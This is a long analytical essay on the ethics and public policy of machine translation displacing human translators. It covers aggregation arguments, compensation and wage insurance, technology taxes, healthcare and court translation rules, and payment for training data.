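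In an online survey that Voorhoeve reports, 64 percent of 532 people gave this pair of answers. Another 31 percent thought no number of either condition could outweigh a death, and only 4 percent thought enough of either could. The respondents were mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, but events in Oregon suggest that the view is more widespread. In 1990 officials there ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor Americans, by cost-effectiveness. They put capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis, which caused an outcry.

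The rule seems to favour translators when it is applied to one translation at a time. A traveller ought to do without one translated menu if that would save a stranger's career, so her claim doesn't count. But a policy on translation software affects every text she will ever translate. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, suggests judging a whole series of small decisions together for this reason. Most people would probably think that she may keep $1,550 for herself even if it could save a stranger's career. If so, her claim does count, and more than 100 million such claims would easily outweigh those of 73,900 translators and interpreters.

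### A patient among the tourists

Translation software also produces some very large gains. A patient who can't tell a doctor about her penicillin allergy has a stronger claim than any translator. Tomlin found that the middle position is ambiguous when one side has both strong and weak claims. It could require a claim to be strong enough compared with the strongest claim on either side, or only compared with the strongest claim on the opposite side.

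Suppose that 1,000 translators will lose their careers unless a government bans translation software, and that 100,000 migrants need the software to read letters from landlords and schools. Each migrant's claim is strong enough to be weighed against a lost career, though not against a death, and together the migrants' claims outweigh the translators'. The government should therefore allow the software.

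The government then learns that one patient will die without the software. If a claim counts only when it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on either side, the migrants' claims no longer count. The choice is now between one death and 1,000 lost careers. If the careers outweigh the death, learning that the software would save a life means the government should ban it. In Tomlin's version, a lifeboat crew on its way to rescue a group of people has to turn around after learning that one of them is dying.

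If claims only have to be strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the opposite side, the migrants' claims still count and the software stays. But the claim of a translator who would lose only a few small jobs doesn't count, even though it is as strong as a migrant's, because the dying patient is on the opposite side from her. Tomlin suspects that every version of the rule either treats equal claims unequally or lets an extra claim weaken the side it joins, and rejects it for this reason. Mann defends it in *The relevance view*.

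Adding up avoids both problems, but it does so by allowing enough translated menus to outweigh the patient's life.

In practice, governments rarely face such a choice. Tomlin points out that a health budget can usually help some people with each condition, and a government can likewise treat different uses of translation differently. The patient's claim is a strong reason to provide translation in hospitals, but it has little bearing on advertising copy. She also has a claim to a translation she can rely on, which for some languages still means a human one.

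### Before and after the losers are known

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a careful driver accidentally kills Bob, a pedestrian. Given the accident, Bob would have been better off in a city without cars, but beforehand he would probably have accepted the tiny risk in return for a lifetime of convenience. In his 1998 book, Scanlon judged principles by how things turn out for each person, but he and most other contractualists now judge them at least partly by people's prospects beforehand.

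Roughly one American worker in 2,200 is a translator or interpreter. Someone who doesn't yet know what job she will have therefore faces a one-in-2,200 chance of losing $212,000, which is an expected loss of about $96. That is far less than the $1,550 she might gain from free translation, so she should accept the software.

The answer depends on when the risk is assessed. If a student who started a translation degree in 2015 had a 30 percent chance of such a loss, her expected loss was $63,600, about 40 times her gain. Bob's risk was much like everyone else's, but the risk from translation software falls mainly on people who have already chosen the profession.

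Judging beforehand can also be unfair to people whom nobody can identify yet. The encyclopedia gives an example by Sophia Reibetanz in which 100 people work in a field that contains an unexploded mine. Only one other person can disarm it, and doing so will certainly give her pneumonia. If she refuses, one of the workers will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker has only a 1 percent chance of being injured, so each worker's expected harm is a tenth of hers. Comparing individuals' prospects beforehand would allow her to refuse, even though someone would then be hurt much worse.

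Translators are in her position, because they already know they will lose. Nobody knows which patients the software will help next year, and each migrant has only a small chance of being one of them. Comparing individuals' prospects would therefore give the patients too little weight.

### Expectations, consent and contribution

The arguments so far would apply to anyone who loses a large sum. Translators also have claims that come from how they lost it.

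Many translators spent years learning languages and a trade, and reasonably expected to make a living from them. The usual reply is that every innovation disappoints someone, and that protecting all such expectations would have meant keeping telephone operators in jobs that were no longer needed. On Scanlon's account, an assurance binds the person who gives it when there is good reason to believe that the other person wants it and may rely on it. Clients never assured translators of work for life. New York taxi drivers had a stronger claim when the city let ride-hailing companies in, because they had bought permits that the city kept limited.

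Expectations can matter even when no one made a promise. According to the encyclopedia, contractualists think a person must bear a burden herself if others did enough to help her avoid it. By that standard, a student who chose translation in 2024, after two years of headlines about ChatGPT, has a weaker claim than someone who chose it in 1995. A 55-year-old translator saw the same headlines but had few ways to act on them.

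Translators also never agreed to the change, but a client doesn't need a translator's permission to hire a different one. English judges took this view in 1410, when two Gloucester schoolmasters sued a rival whose new school had forced them to lower their fees. The court held that they had suffered a loss but no legal wrong. This reply is stronger for a company that translates its own newsletter than for a hospital that chooses software on behalf of its patients, who didn't agree to it either.

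Finally, developers trained their systems partly on translators' work without paying for that use. Translators can ask for payment even though helping to build a competitor gives them no right to keep their clients, since nobody owns a market. Their claim to payment doesn't depend on having lost anything, and it doesn't weaken as more people benefit.

### Stopping the change or paying for it

The rescuers in Scanlon's example can help Jones only by stopping the match. If they could numb his arm and leave the transmitter running, hardly anyone would object to letting the match continue. Translators mostly lose income, which money can replace. Voorhoeve's rule applies only when it is impossible to satisfy everyone's claims, but a country can let people use translation software and also compensate translators.

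A right to stop the software would take it away from every user, including the patient. Compensating translators for the $1.33 billion loss in the earlier ledger would cost each American chatbot user about 96 cents a month. A user's objection to paying that is weak compared with a translator's objection to losing a career. So even people who side with Jones have a better argument for compensating translators than for stopping the software.

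Money can't replace everything translators lose, since some would rather translate for less than do something else for more. Compensation is also hard to limit to one profession, because copywriters and call-centre workers who lose their jobs to the same software can make most of the same arguments. Including them would raise the cost well above 96 cents.

### Do losses deserve extra weight?

People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who called this loss aversion, estimated in 1992 that the median person in their experiment gave losses about 2.25 times as much weight as gains. With that multiplier, translators' $1.33 billion loss would count as about $3 billion. To balance it, translation would have to account for 1.7 percent of the $172 billion value of chatbots, instead of 0.8 percent.

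One reason to count losses this way is that a translator who has taken out a mortgage based on her income suffers more from losing $18,000 than she would have enjoyed gaining it. But the multiplier leaves out people who would have become translators, because they never had the income to lose. Like willingness to accept, it also favours whatever already exists.

Part of the extra pain may also fade as people get used to a lower income, although the pay gap in the earlier example lasted 19 years. Distributional weights already give large losses more weight, so adding a multiplier for loss aversion could count the same harm twice. The multiplier of 2.25 comes from 25 graduate students choosing between gambles, which is weak evidence about losing a career. Surveys that follow displaced translators' finances and wellbeing for several years would be a better guide to how much extra weight their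 losses deserve.

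## How the measurements bear on policy decisions

A hospital that wants to replace its translators with software needs to know how often the software makes harmful mistakes. The translators' losses matter more to a government deciding whether to compensate them. Each decision in the table needs its own evidence, and only purchasing decisions have much of it.

| Decision | Measurement needed | What exists |
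|---|---|---|
| May a hospital, court or agency use software instead of a person? | Harmful errors by language and type of text, the cost of each error, and what people would get otherwise | Error rates for some languages, hardly anything on cost |
| Should displaced translators get money or training? | All of the same people's income, before and after | Rate surveys and translation income from platforms |
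| Should governments tax or slow the software? | Its effect on wages at every level of pay | Estimates of missing jobs, little on wages |
| Should AI developers pay for translators' text? | Whose text they used, and how much worse the system would be without it | Almost nothing public |

### Buying translation for hospitals

*Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows American health providers that receive federal money to use machine translation. But a qualified human translator must review the result if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original is complex, non-literal or technical. A hospital would therefore need a translator to review machine-translated discharge instructions, but not car-park notices.

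The review requirement has survived two recent changes. In October 2025 a federal court struck down only the gender identity parts of the same rule, and the Department of Health and Human Services' *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health* (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force. In July 2026 the department also ended liability for policies that harm one group more than others regardless of intent (disparate impact) under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The review requirement comes from the Affordable Care Act, and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change affects only Title VI.

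The law is less clear about live conversation, which software handles worse than written instructions. Providers must offer a qualified interpreter, but according to Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, the rules don't clearly cover or exclude AI tools.

The US health department based its requirement for human review of critical machine-translated text on error rates. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* quotes the department's conclusion that every study it reviewed had found rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". That was before the 2024 rule, and studies since then have found large differences between languages. A requirement that made sense for Spanish in 2022 may now cost more than it saves, while patients who speak Somali still need it.

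Regulators could instead waive the review for a particular language and type of text once a system passes a test. If linguists check 300 typical passages and find no harmful errors, the true rate of such errors is probably below 1 percent. The linguists would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the software, and a hospital whose patients speak 40 languages would need 40 tests. Languages with few speakers might never be tested, so human review would have to remain the default.

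American states are taking different approaches to interpreting and translation in hospitals. The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *H 7931* (2026) would require hospitals to provide certified interpreters wherever a certification exists for the language. A New Jersey bill described by BillTrack50 (2026) would let hospitals meet part of their duty to deaf patients with AI-assisted interpreting, if the health commissioner approves it. New York now requires hospitals to translate essential documents into any language spoken by at least 1 percent of the local population, according to *New York Mandate S6288B and the 1% Threshold*, an article by LanguageLine, which sells such services. A population threshold determines who gets a translation but doesn't set a standard for its quality.

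In England, 2018 NHS guidance for primary care told commissioners to avoid tools such as Google Translate because nobody could assure their quality. That was reasonable given the lack of evidence, but such a ban also discourages the testing that would provide it.

### Federal agencies and courts

In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked an order from 2000 that had told federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. In a memo of 14 July, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (Department of Justice, 2025), the Attorney General encouraged agencies to consider offering some services only in English where the law allows, and to consider "responsible use" of AI and machine translation for the rest. Under the memo, agencies should translate mission-critical information accurately and state that the English version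 is authoritative, but they don't have to drop any existing service.

The memo applies only to federal agencies, as the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out, so it doesn't change the duties of hospitals or state courts that receive federal money. But those duties have become harder to enforce. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules that December, and a 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred private plaintiffs from suing on that basis.

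The older guidance asked institutions to weigh four factors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies* (2025): the size of the language group, how often the institution served it, the importance of the service, and the cost. Under that test, cheap software should have led to more translation, because translation that was too expensive at $0.12 a word might be reasonable at almost no cost. The memo instead suggests that agencies spend the savings on English teaching. Neither approach requires agencies to measure errors, so an agency that follows the memo will know how much it saved on translation but not how many people missed a deadline.

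Two Wisconsin bills would have gone further. The Wisconsin Legislature's *2025 Assembly Bill 292* (2025) would have let judges use AI instead of a human interpreter in any civil or criminal case, without requiring the person who needed the interpreter to waive the right to a human one. It never reached a floor vote. A broader bill, which would also have made English the state's official language, passed the Assembly by 51 votes to 45 in January 2026 and failed in the Senate on 23 March, according to LegiScan's *WI AB377*.

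Supporters of Wisconsin's bill to allow AI court interpreting wanted to save money and relieve a shortage of interpreters. Opponents warned of wrongful jailings and of appeals that could cancel the savings. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Legal Groups Warn AI Court Interpreters Could Jeopardize Rights* (2026) reports that sponsors responded by excluding cases in which someone is accused of a violent crime. Whether a case involves such an accusation is a poor guide to how much harm an interpreting error would do. A parent could still have lost custody of a child through a machine's mistake, while a defendant in a minor assault case would have had a human interpreter. The bill also didn't define the tools it allowed or set up any oversight, according to Slator's *Wisconsin Bill Proposes English as State Language, and Allows AI Court Interpreting*.

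Wisconsin then chose a cheaper form of human interpreting. In April 2026, the governor signed a law that requires interpreters in civil proceedings to work remotely, with some exceptions (Office of Governor Tony Evers' *Gov. Evers Takes Action on Several Bills* (2026)). Estimates of what courts would save with AI should now use the price of a remote interpreter as the baseline, which makes the estimated savings smaller.

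The European Union's 2010 directive on interpretation and translation gives suspects in criminal cases a right to an interpreter and to written translations of essential documents, such as the charges and the judgment. The quality must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair, and suspects can complain if it isn't. This standard can apply to both human and machine translation. But a suspect who can't understand the original will struggle to complain about the translation, so the standard would work better if courts also had independent linguists check a random sample of cases.

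### Compensating people who lose work

Unemployment insurance in the United States normally excludes the self-employed, who account for almost all of the recent fall in translators' jobs. A temporary federal programme paid them benefits during the pandemic but ended in 2021.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs because of imports or offshoring, offered training and longer benefits. Workers applied as a group from one firm, which ruled out most freelancers, and losing clients to software did not qualify a worker for help. Congress let the programme's authority to accept new workers lapse in 2022.

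The programme appears to raise the earnings of the workers it does cover. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compares similar applicants who were assigned, more or less at random, to investigators who differed in how readily they approved applications. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. An earlier government-funded evaluation found that participants earned less than similar unemployed workers over four years, but they spent much of that time in training, and the comparison workers may have had better prospects.

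Even the favourable estimate would cover less than a quarter of the $212,000 that the 45-year-old translator in the earlier example loses.

The programme also included wage insurance, which pays part of the difference between an old wage and a lower new one. Workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid less than $50,000 a year could receive half the difference for two years, up to $10,000 in total. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, compares people just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the extra taxes and lower benefit payments covered the cost. But a Canadian randomised trial in the 1990s, which offered displaced workers 75 percent of their lost earnings if they quickly found full-time work, raised employment slightly at first and had no lasting effect.

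If the translator were 50 and moved from a $60,000 job to a $48,000 one, wage insurance would pay her the full $10,000, about 6 percent of her lifetime loss of about $176,000. Wage insurance is better at getting people back to work quickly than at replacing the earnings they lose over a career.

A freelancer's income is also hard to insure because it often falls slowly. Suppose she earns $70,000, then $55,000, then $40,000 as clients leave, and finally takes a job at $42,000. If the insurer pays half of her loss, she gets $14,000 a year if the loss is measured from her first year's income, $6,500 if it is measured from the three-year average, and nothing if it is measured from the last year's income.

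Since 2022, self-employed people in France who close a business that is no longer viable have been able to claim about €800 a month for six months. They usually have to show that their taxable income fell by at least 30 percent in a year. A translator whose income falls by 15 percent a year never meets that test, although she loses more than half her income in five years. A scheme for freelancers should therefore compare income over several years. It should also include income from other work.

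### Taxing translation software

If a government could identify and compensate everyone who lost from a new technology, it would have no reason to tax the technology. In practice, it mostly observes incomes, and taxing high incomes to help low earners discourages some work. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) shows that a technology tax can be worthwhile under these conditions. If the technology widens the gap between high and low wages, a small tax on it narrows the gap and reduces the need to redistribute through the income tax.

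"Robots, Trade, and Luddism" gives a formula for the optimal tax on a new technology. The formula doesn't require a full model of the economy, only estimates of how additional use of the technology changes wages at each level of pay, how strongly people respond to income tax, current tax rates, and spending on the technology. With American data, it gives an optimal tax of 1 to 3.7 percent on robots and 0.03 to 0.11 percent on imports from China. The paper also finds that the optimal tax may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is rising.

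Most studies of translation measure jobs or translation income, not total wages, so they provide little evidence about wage inequality. Translators' median pay is a little above the national median, so their losses don't clearly widen the gap between rich and poor. Translation software might widen it by reducing the extra pay that bilingual call-centre agents and care workers earn, but nobody has measured that effect by pay level.

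Free translation services would be hard to tax, since any percentage of a zero price is zero. A 3.7 percent tax on last year's direct sales of machine translation, about $1.4 billion worldwide, would raise $52 million. A tax of a tenth of a cent per word on the trillion words Google translates each month would raise up to $12 billion a year, but mainly from people who would never have hired a translator. Many of them would stop translating, and businesses could avoid the tax by running a downloadable model on their own computers.

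The better argument for slowing the technology is about timing. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles conclude that governments should tax robots only while workers who can no longer change occupation are still working. Applying this to translation would require knowing how many translators can't move to other work, and at what age moving becomes difficult. Since free machine translation has been available for two decades, a tax now would also come too late for many of them.

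### Paying for training data

Employment figures have little bearing on whether developers should pay for translators' text, where the difficulty is proving what developers used. Yamada points out that even a translator who still holds her rights would find it very hard to show that a particular translation was in the training data. The summaries the European Union requires from developers describe datasets and major websites, not individual contributors.

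Some neighbouring fields have collective licences that cover AI, but Yamada finds no comparable arrangement for translators. The American Copyright Clearance Center added some internal uses of AI to its company licences in 2024. STIM, the Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters, launched a licence for training AI on music in 2025.

The price of using translations for AI training is uncertain. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins reportedly offered authors half of a $5,000 fee per book for three years of use in AI training. For a 90,000-word book, the full fee comes to 5.6 cents a word. That is nearly 19 times the rate in the earlier example, where a $10-million-a-year fund for 10 billion translated words comes to 0.3 cents a word over three years. Commercial translations would probably sell for less than books, but there is no public market that would establish their price.

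Yamada proposes a different remedy at each stage. Translators could bargain collectively with agencies, using model contracts that require separate consent and payment for AI training. Machine-readable labels on translated files could show whether developers may train on those files, which would make the European right to opt out easier to use. Yamada also wants Japan to introduce an opt-out and require developers to disclose their training data. These measures would mainly protect future work, because they can't remove old translations from systems already trained on them.

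Yamada also distinguishes between companies that sell access to their systems and public-interest projects that release translation models for anyone to use. Charging these projects could hurt speakers of small languages, who have the fewest alternatives. A licence could exempt the projects, as long as companies couldn't use the free models to avoid paying.

### What layoff reports would miss

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who file mass-layoff notices whether AI or automation contributed. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies and federal agencies to regularly report how many people they laid off, hired, retrained or decided not to replace because of AI.

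Such reports would be useful for studying large employers, but they would show very little about translation. A client who stops sending a freelancer work doesn't lay anyone off. If an agency lays off an employee because a client switched to ChatGPT, it may honestly report falling demand as the cause, and many agencies are too small to have to report.

Better data would start with separate occupational codes for translators, interpreters and sign language interpreters, who now share one code in the American classification. The next revision is due in 2028.

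Larger surveys would be of limited help. The American Community Survey reaches roughly 1 percent of the population a year, so it would include only about 200 of the country's 20,700 self-employed translators and interpreters. In a sample that small, a change of up to about 18 percent between two years could be due to chance.

Tax records cover nearly everyone. Self-employed Americans enter a business code on their tax returns, and one code is for translation and interpretation. Statisticians could follow the total income, including wages from later jobs, of everyone who used that code in 2019 or whose employer reported them in a comparable job. They could do this for ten years and publish averages without revealing anyone's identity. This would show what happened to people who left the profession, which the rate surveys can't. It would miss undeclared income and people who chose a different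 code because they also write or teach.

Tax returns don't record hours, so they can't show whether post-editing has lowered hourly pay. A yearly survey could measure this by asking a random sample of translators for their last five invoices and, for each one, the number of words, the fee, the hours worked and whether the client supplied a machine draft. A random sample would be much better than volunteers, even if smaller.

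Measuring the benefits requires the choice experiment on translation tools, which nobody has yet run. Enforcing only one choice in 200, as the Facebook researchers did, would keep the payments small. If 2,000 people took part and the ten selected accepted $100 each, the payments would total $1,000. Recruiting migrants and checking that participants gave up the tools as promised would cost far more.

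### The case against special treatment

Many economists would offer no help specifically to translators. Employers and consumers constantly change what they buy, and if each affected occupation had its own programme, administrators would have to decide whether a worker had lost clients to software, a recession or a rival. This is often unclear even to the worker. Well-organised professions would also probably get help before call-centre workers, who may have smaller savings and fewer qualifications.

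The evidence gives this argument some support. The number of salaried translators and interpreters has held up so far, and workers in Sweden's declining occupations lost little on average. Many moved to other work without a programme designed for their occupation, though Sweden's general support system is generous.

The argument is weaker for policies that aren't meant to protect translators. Requiring someone to check a discharge sheet translated into Somali protects the patient, and paying for training data settles a claim about how developers used someone's work. The case for either policy doesn't depend on translators deserving more help than other workers.

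The case for general programmes is strongest for compensation, but these programmes have to include the people who need them. A self-employed translator or taxi driver can lose most of their income without qualifying for unemployment benefit. Opening unemployment and wage insurance to the self-employed, with benefits based on several years of taxed income, would help both, and neither would have to prove that software caused the loss.
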